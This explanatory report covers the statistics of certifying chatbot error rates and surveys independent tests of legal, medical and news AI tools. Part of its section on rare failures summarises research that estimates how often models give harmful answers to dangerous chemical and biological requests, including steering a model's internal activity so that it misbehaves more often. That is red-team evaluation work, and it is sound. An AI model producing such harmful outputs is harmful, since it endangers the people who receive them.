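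Solving for n instead gives the test size a claim requires. The railway's claim of an error rate under 2% requires 149 error-free answers. A claim of under 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000, and a claim of under 1 in 100,000, which one vendor has advertised, requires about 300,000. At three minutes an answer, an expert could check 3,000 answers in a month of full-time work, but 300,000 would take more than eight years.

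### A test with some errors

Clopper and Pearson worked out the general case in 1934. If the test finds k errors, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are false. When k is 0, the left side reduces to (1 − p)^n, the formula for an error-free test. For other values of k, p is a quantile of the beta distribution, which is the form that *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses. A spreadsheet can compute it with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

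*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof of the bound. A low error count becomes less likely as the true error rate rises, so the bound can fall below the true rate only when the tester draws one of the 5% of samples with the fewest errors.

For the railway's 12 errors in 1,000 answers, the exact one-sided bound is 1.94%, which just meets the claim of under 2%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which assigns half of the 5% risk to the possibility that the true rate is below the range. That version gives 2.09%, so the chatbot fails. The rougher approximation also split the risk, so its 1.9% should be compared with 2.09% and was too low. A certificate only has to guard against too many errors, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but the tester should choose it before seeing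 the results.

Each error the tester finds increases the number of answers needed to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Answers needed to show under 2% | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 236 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 313 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 523 | 10,500 | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 845 | 17,000 | 1.7 million |

The smallest test in each column is a poor choice for most companies because it fails many good systems. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a chatbot's true error rate is half that, the chatbot will make at least one error in 3,000 answers, and so fail, 78% of the time. With 19,500 answers and up to 12 errors allowed, the same chatbot would pass about 80% of the time.

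The tester also has to fix the number of answers in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plot the bounds as the sample grows, and the bounds jump whenever a failure turns up. A company watching the plot could stop the test as soon as the bound dipped below its limit, which would raise the risk of a wrongful pass above 5%.

### Seventy-five answers about five documents

AINGENS (2026), which makes software for medical writers, announced in March that its product MACg had produced no hallucinations in a pilot test. The testers uploaded five publications, including phase 3 drug trials and one systematic review, and asked 15 set questions about each. Some questions were about figures such as sample sizes and p-values, others about the study's limitations or the authors' interpretation. One reviewer with a pharmacy doctorate compared the 75 answers with the publications and found no errors.

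If the answers were independent, the bound would be 3.9%. But if the software misreads the columns of a results table, it will probably get the sample size, the effect and the p-value wrong together. In the extreme case, the 15 answers about a publication are either all right or all wrong, so checking more than one adds no information. The effective sample size is then 5, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

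The truth is probably somewhere between 3.9% and 45%. Survey statisticians handle this kind of clustering by converting the answers to an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same document. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 75 answers are equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 9, and the bound is 27%. A tester can't tell from the pilot which correlation is closer to the true one, since it takes some errors to see whether they cluster.

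Even the 45% holds only if the five publications were drawn at random from those that customers will upload. AINGENS calls the study a single-rater pilot in a non-adversarial setting and plans larger tests with several reviewers, which is fair. Its chief executive's conclusion that the test "proves that it works" goes much too far. Asking one question about each of 75 publications would have made the test far stronger with the same number of answers, though it would have taken the reviewer longer.

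This problem arises when the tester samples documents or conversations and then takes several questions from each. Similar questions don't cause it by themselves. If a tenth of passengers ask about the same strike, about a tenth of a random sample will too, and the binomial bound remains valid even if the chatbot gets all of those questions wrong.

### Running the same question again

A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so testers often run each question several times. How much this helps depends on whether they want what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, on the test's own questions, or generalized accuracy, on all similar ones. With n questions and K runs of each, the sampling variances are:

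- Benchmark accuracy: W / (n × K)
- Generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × K)

W is the variation between runs of the same question, and B is the variation between questions in how often the model gets them right. Running each question more times shrinks W's contribution to the uncertainty but not B's, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include B's contribution.

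Two chatbots can each score 98% on 1,000 questions in different ways. One always fails the same 20 questions, while the other has a 2% chance of getting any question wrong. After ten runs of each question, the margin of error on the second chatbot's generalized accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points. The first chatbot's margin is still about 0.9 points, because its extra runs add no new information.

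The job site Indeed's engineering blog post *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) gives a simple recipe for such data. The tester creates many new samples by drawing questions at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw and keeping all of a question's runs together. The middle 95% of the samples' accuracies is the confidence interval. This works well for ordinary accuracy scores, but it can't replace the exact bound when errors are very rare. If the test found no errors, every new sample also contains none, and the interval for the error rate runs from zero to zero.

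Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, a tool that is established in other fields but that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P is the probability that the model answers the question correctly. The GLMM treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution's shape from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If the real difficulties don't follow that shape, or depend strongly on which model is answering, the interval may be too narrow. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

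Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the GLMM gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted how hard the questions were for the models.

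The split between B and W also differed between two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task involved word problems about small tables, and the other involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table problems, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to the next.

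For a truthfulness certificate, the GLMM looks more useful for finding bad questions than for setting the bound. Three errors in 3,000 answers would provide very little evidence about the shape of the difficulty curve, so the assumed shape would largely determine the bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound is wider but needs no such assumption.

### Certificates for a family of prompts

All of these bounds require random sampling, and real questions aren't always available to sample. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) instead wrote a program that generates questions. They then certified models on the questions it could produce. They first called the method QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C.

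The program works from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. A medical graph, for example, may link a drug to a disease it treats and to another disease that makes the drug dangerous. The program picks a small part of the graph at random and turns it into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe with another. It adds passages containing the facts needed for the answer. In the harder version, it shuffles these passages and mixes in others about related but irrelevant things. The model chooses from several options. For each family of questions, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 250 prompts and calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

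They certified 2024 models, now long out of date, on 50 families of general-knowledge questions and nine of medical ones. GPT-4o scored 88% on a fixed set of general-knowledge questions. Its average certified range was 80–89% on the plain generated prompts, but only 62–74% on those with shuffled and distracting passages. On medical questions, the range fell from 97–100% to 85–95%. A company that tested only plain prompts would have missed most of these errors.

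The number of possible prompts doesn't affect the bound, so a random sample of 250 is as informative about a billion prompts as about a million. The sample size does limit how low the bound can go. Even a perfect score on 250 prompts only shows, with the one-sided bound, an error rate below 1.2%. The ranges above are averages over many certificates, each with its own 5% risk of being wrong, so the 95% confidence doesn't apply to them.

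The weakness of this approach is that customers don't ask questions at the frequencies set in the program. Chaudhary and colleagues, for example, chose path lengths evenly so that the more numerous short paths wouldn't dominate. A railway could write templates for every combination of ticket type, payment method and reason for cancellation, and would learn a good deal about rare combinations. To turn the result into an error rate for passengers, it would still have to weight the combinations by how often they come up. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), a published version of Chaudhary and colleagues' work, still certifies the designed distribution of prompts, not a record of use.

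*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying such families. The language covers earlier certificates for fairness, safety over several turns of conversation and questions on knowledge graphs, and it can use the same Clopper–Pearson calculation for all of them. It also makes the conditions for independence explicit. Every trial must start afresh, so the judge can't carry anything over from one answer to the next, and the tools must behave the same way throughout. A supplier who quietly updates the judge's model halfway through the test breaks the second condition.

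If a chatbot gives a false answer 2% of the time and its errors are independent, a conversation with ten answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one false answer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses the same problem for safety, where multiplying the guarantees for each turn gives an overall guarantee that weakens exponentially with the number of turns. The paper gets a somewhat better guarantee by modelling how conversations move between kinds of topic. A company that wants to make a claim about conversations can avoid most of this problem by sampling whole conversations and counting how many contain an error.

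### Rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers worked out decades ago how much testing it takes to verify a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a computer would average about ten billion hours between failures, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

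Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered a more sophisticated method, in which a tester tracks how the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs, then extends that trend to predict the rate after the next fix. But the remaining bugs appear ever more rarely. For one of the programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take about 340,000 years.

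Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that society can decline to use such a system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding requirement. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

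A refund chatbot is much easier to test than a flight computer, because the tester can run many copies at once and produce 300,000 answers quickly. Checking the answers is harder. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that doubts about whatever decides if an output is correct had become more important. In a chatbot test, a judge makes that decision, and even a judge with an error rate of 0.1% can raise more false alarms than there are real errors.

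### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Some AI researchers try to get below these limits by extracting more information from each question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model will misbehave in response to a prompt, rather than just recording whether it did. That probability may be 1 in 10,000 for one prompt and 1 in 50 for another. The riskiest prompts in a small test then give some idea of how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

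Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If q is the probability of misbehaviour for the riskiest prompt, the theory suggests that −log q shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. They estimate this factor from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

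For example, a tester might find that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so −log q has fallen by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, about a third of the forecasts were too low. They assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution, and they extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many prompts. Applying the method to a refund chatbot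 would mean asking each question hundreds of times and judging every answer.

Repeated sampling can reveal harmful responses that a single response misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

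To avoid drawing so many responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, draw responses from this altered version, and weight each bad response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original / probability under the altered version), summed over the bad responses among k draws

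If 100 of 500 responses are bad, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to produce each bad one, the estimate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues got similar savings when they measured hallucination. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing of a refund question is a poor guide to the risk when the next passenger phrases it differently.

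Importance sampling can fail without visible signs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the altered model may rarely fail in some of the ways the original does, which makes the estimate very unstable or causes it to collapse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, describes a related method that searches for inputs that trigger a failure. For the rarest failures, the method often finds no such inputs and returns an estimate of zero, the same result it would give for a model that never fails.

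Newer methods try to reduce these problems. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one, and keep shifting effort towards unfinished responses that seem to be heading for a failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the AI system itself so that a small test better predicts its worst failures.

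None of these estimates is an upper bound, so they can't replace the binomial calculation in a certificate. Nazeri and colleagues criticise the earlier methods for giving no guarantee of accuracy. Their own method gives a guaranteed lower bound. It searches for harmful responses to a given prompt and adds up their probabilities, and the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. A result of 1 in 1,000 would prove that the system fails at least that often, which is a good reason to refuse a certificate. A low result wouldn't be a reason to grant one, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

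### Starting with some evidence

A tester who already has grounds for trusting a system may not need the full 300,000 answers. The bounds above use only the test results, whereas Bayesian statistics combines those results with a prior, a probability the tester assigned beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest considering the probability that a piece of software is perfect, meaning that it never fails in the way that matters. They argue that careful design and mathematical proof are evidence of perfection. Such work aims to remove all errors, so it is better evidence that no errors remain than it is for any particular error rate.

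The effect on the size of the test depends heavily on the prior. In a deliberately pessimistic version, a system is either perfect, with prior probability c, or wrong exactly once in 100,000 answers. After n error-free answers, the probability that it is perfect is:

c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.99999^n)

If c is 50%, the tester needs about 294,000 error-free answers to raise this probability to 95%, so the test is barely shorter. If c is 90%, about 75,000 are enough. If c is already 95%, the tester needs no test, which is a good reason to check the evidence for that figure.

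A language model that composes its own answers is unlikely to be perfect, since there is nearly always some small probability that it will give a false one. Perfection is more plausible for a simple program that looks up a refund deadline in a table. The railway could instead count 200,000 error-free answers from the previous version of its chatbot toward the 300,000. But that assumes the new version is at least as reliable, which is one of the things the test was meant to check.

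Setting better priors would require better records. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry had spent two decades recommending good practices without collecting much evidence of how well they worked. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

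## What independent tests found in law, medicine and news

Independent tests of vendors' accuracy claims are unusually well documented in law. ChatGPT had invented cases for a New York lawyer, who then faced sanctions, and from 2023 companies that sell legal research software assured lawyers that their new AI tools would not do the same. The 2024 preprint *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a database and gives the language model the documents it finds, along with the user's question.

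### Legal research tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that preprint, reports how three of these products answered 202 questions in spring 2024. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers. The answers to 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 were based on a mistake about the law.

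Legal experts graded each response by hand. Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support what it said. For example, a response that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites a case about police questioning would count as hallucinated. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

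LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. The third product, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one question in six, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

A fourth reviewer graded 48 of the responses again without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them. That is respectable for legal work, but experts who disagree about one answer in seven could not determine whether a tool meets a 2% limit.

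The vendors' defence depended partly on what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations were real, and the links did lead to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* would also pass LexisNexis's test. Thomson Reuters's executives publicly used two definitions, one covering only invented authorities and the other any plausible falsehood.

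Thomson Reuters also objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's practice guides, instead of Westlaw's main AI tool. The researchers hadn't had access to the Westlaw tool. They then got access, tested it in late May 2024, and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

A better objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual ones. Magesh and colleagues accept this and say they weren't estimating the error rate in everyday use, because only the vendors have the data for that. Their test still refuted the claim of being "hallucination-free", since a single counterexample is enough to do so.

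The study is also out of date. The tools it tested ran on models from 2024. LexisNexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025. The online law journal LLRX calls people who still quote the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". That's harsh, but buyers do need other evidence to judge today's tools.

### Newer legal tests

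Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published a larger comparison, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. Law firms wrote 200 research questions with reference answers. ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions, as did a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covered sources and presentation, the AI products got 74–78% and the lawyers got 69%.

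The markers gave partial credit, so a product could score 80% for accuracy by answering four questions in five perfectly or by leaving something out of every answer. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were false. The lawyers may have lost marks because they wrote shorter answers that omitted points in the reference answer.

The bigger problem is that vendors could withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis had already withdrawn from Vals AI's first report, which covered other legal tasks, explaining that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). That may well be true, but a vendor that updates its product often could say the same about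 any test it did badly on. A certifier would have to require vendors to agree to publication before they see their scores.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the two market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool said yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI too often said no, missing 71% of the laws it should have found. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background information that the other systems received.

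Accuracy also depended on how a user asked the question. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 of the questions about three states at a time instead of all the states at once, half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A certificate for one of these modes would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy in the other.

The study's most useful finding for a certifier is that at least 8% of the answer key was wrong. The key came from a US Department of Labor survey that takes a team of government lawyers over six months. The Stanford researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83% against this key, with 181 apparent false positives. When the researchers looked up the laws, they found that 135 of the 181 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. STARA's corrected accuracy was 92%.

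They made this correction only for STARA, which some of them had helped to build. For the commercial tools they checked three questions, on which 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 turned out to be right. A full correction probably wouldn't give either product a good score, and it might even lower Lexis+ AI's, since some of its "no" answers were marked right only because the government lawyers had overlooked the same law.

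*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. On the data protection questions, the best system combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. When GPT-5 used a different search method, 36% of its answers contained one. Buyers who ask only which language model a product uses would miss that difference.

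Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. For several systems it is higher than the ordinary rate, which counts both contradicted and unsupported claims. That can't be right under their definitions, so the stricter figures are best ignored.

Error rates also depend on what kind of law a model cites. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and precedent that language models mentioned in their exam answers. The models got 15% of statute mentions and 67% of precedent mentions wrong. A single error rate for legal citations would depend mostly on the mix of statutes and precedents the questions called for.

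Published tests can't settle whether legal tools have become more truthful, because, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), they measure different tasks and appear too slowly to keep up with the products. LLRX says the tools are much better than in 2024, and anyone who has used the old and new versions would probably agree. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

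Court records don't show how often AI tools make errors either. A public list of cases with AI hallucinations had reached 2,203 entries by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. This shows a growing burden on the courts, but the count would also rise if more lawyers used AI or more judges checked citations. Some of the cases involve specialist tools. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*.

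### How the vendors changed their promises

In May 2026, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compared the companies' current web pages with archived copies. A 2024 LexisNexis blog post was originally titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The title now says "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free", although the page's address still contains the old wording. The opening paragraph, which contained the original promise, is gone. In one US case, a lawyer had quoted that paragraph to explain why he trusted the tool, and he later had to pay a $3,500 fine.

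Thomson Reuters changed its claim from avoiding hallucinations to reducing them, and told users to verify everything. vLex replaced "Safeguarding against hallucination" with "Trust but verify". The start-up UnlikelyAI dropped "hallucination-free" from its marketing but still implies it. LLRX found little sign that Harvey, another large vendor, had ever promised perfection. Harvey published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

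The LLRX article reports less exaggeration than its author expected. The record covers only written marketing, and salespeople may have promised more in training sessions. Still, this is a rare case of vendors withdrawing a truthfulness claim after an independent test. They did not announce that the claim had been wrong, so a lawyer who bought the software in 2024 would have had to notice the edited web page to learn of the change.

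Some vendors now publish tests instead. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is a vice-president at Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel and designed the benchmark. Even no errors on 50 independent tasks would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

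### Notes of medical consultations

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors compare 450 such notes with transcripts of the consultations. The notes came from 18 versions of a system built on GPT-4, which is now long out of date.

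The doctors looked for false statements and omissions separately, and called an error major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

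Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. A certificate that covered only false statements would have missed most of the major errors. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added to get a total error rate of about 5%.

Asgari and colleagues changed the prompts and the steps of the process, which brought the rate of major errors below published rates for notes written by people. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study's own error counts, because the human rates came from other studies. The study is also less independent than Magesh and colleagues', because several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells this kind of software. It does report errors by type and severity, which most vendors don't.

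The transcript is a convenient standard because it contains everything the note should be based on, but it can't show whether the patient remembered a dose correctly.

### AI assistants and the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sources, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

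They found a significant problem in 45% of the responses. Many news reports gave only this figure, which covers much more than falsehood. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, while 20% of responses had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses. The other three assistants had a significant problem of some kind in about 34% of responses. All four had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of responses.

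Many errors came from old information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same response. Assistants did much better on stable facts. Leaving aside problems with sources, 9% of responses about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of those about the trade war.

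The journalists knew their own output, which helped them spot altered quotations. They also had an interest in the result, since their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. The testers began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have affected the ratings for sources.

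The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results from the two rounds. The share of responses with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With samples of 362 and 237 responses, chance could easily explain the change in accuracy but probably not the overall improvement. The questions and definitions changed slightly between the rounds. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, which if anything should have made the results worse.

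NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found the opposite trend. Its regular audits ask ten chatbots about false claims circulating online, sometimes neutrally and sometimes as someone spreading the claim might. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

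Much of the increase came from this change. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated the falsehood in 18% of all questions, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every question with that error rate, they would have repeated the falsehood 26% of the time instead of 18%. The remaining rise, from 26% to 35%, may have occurred because the chatbots got worse or because the questions they used to decline were harder. They also debunked more of the claims, 65% compared with 51%, so the same results could have been presented as progress.

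The BBC and NewsGuard results are consistent because the BBC asked ordinary questions, while NewsGuard chose questions that contained a falsehood. An assistant could improve on the BBC's test while getting worse on NewsGuard's.

In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research company, presented a repeat of the EBU test with 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports significant problems in 46% of responses and significant accuracy problems in 19%, almost exactly the EBU's figures. But accuracy problems ranged from 8% for Perplexity to 32% for ChatGPT, whereas the EBU found hardly any difference between assistants. The analysis also reports problems with sources in 27% of responses, a figure that seems to leave out Gemini, which gave no sources at all. Problems appeared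 in 33% of responses to questions based on national newspapers and 60% of responses to those based on specialist magazines.

Results were even worse in a test that checked links. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's top Quebec news throughout September 2025. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the chatbots gave 839 links, of which 311 led to an actual article and only 142 led to one that matched the chatbot's summary.

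EBU members have been looking for ways to continue their research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted figures from the 2025 test. Those figures describe assistants running on models such as GPT-4o, so they don't measure the performance of current assistants.

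### Why the rates differ so much

Put side by side, the results seem to show that AI is far more truthful about medicine than about news:

| Test | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | A sentence in a note that the transcript doesn't support | 1.5% of sentences |
| Das and colleagues, best system on data protection | An unsupported claim | 1.5% of claims, 20% of answers |
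| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement or a source that doesn't support the answer | 17–33% of answers |
| EBU, accuracy only | A significant accuracy problem | 20% of responses |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | A repeated false claim | 35% of responses |

Most of this gap probably comes from how the tests counted errors, what tasks they set and which questions they chose, rather than from the subject. The 191 hallucinations in the medical notes could have affected as many as 42% of the 450 notes, if no note contained more than one. The true share was probably lower, but it could easily have been close to the EBU's 20%. A system that summarises a transcript is also given all the facts, whereas one that answers a legal or news question has to find them. Both NewsGuard and Magesh et al. deliberately chose questions that were likely to produce errors.

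How hard it is to check a claim depends more on the type of claim than on the domain. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, but it takes a lawyer to check whether the case supports the sentence that cites it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this second check should define a legal hallucination, and that it should take account of the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. That is the right standard for a client, but it makes every test much more expensive. A medical transcript is easy to consult, but only a clinician can judge which omissions matter. News facts are often easy to look up, but the answer key may be out of date a week later.

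The claims that held up under testing were narrow. LexisNexis's links led to real documents, and AI products scored higher than lawyers on Vals AI's questions, at least among the vendors that agreed to publication. The broader promise that legal research tools would not hallucinate failed its first independent test, and the companies that made it have mostly stopped repeating it.

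## Holding a target error rate by leaving answers out

A company can lower its chatbot's error rate without improving the underlying model by having the chatbot answer fewer questions or delete the doubtful parts of its answers. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how to set the cutoff for what to leave out so that the remaining errors stay below a chosen limit. But users get fewer and shorter answers, and sometimes none when the limit is strict.

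### Why a model that must answer will sometimes be wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The model this stage produces is called a base model.

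Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random plausible errors. Any base model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

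error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / erroneous responses) − δ

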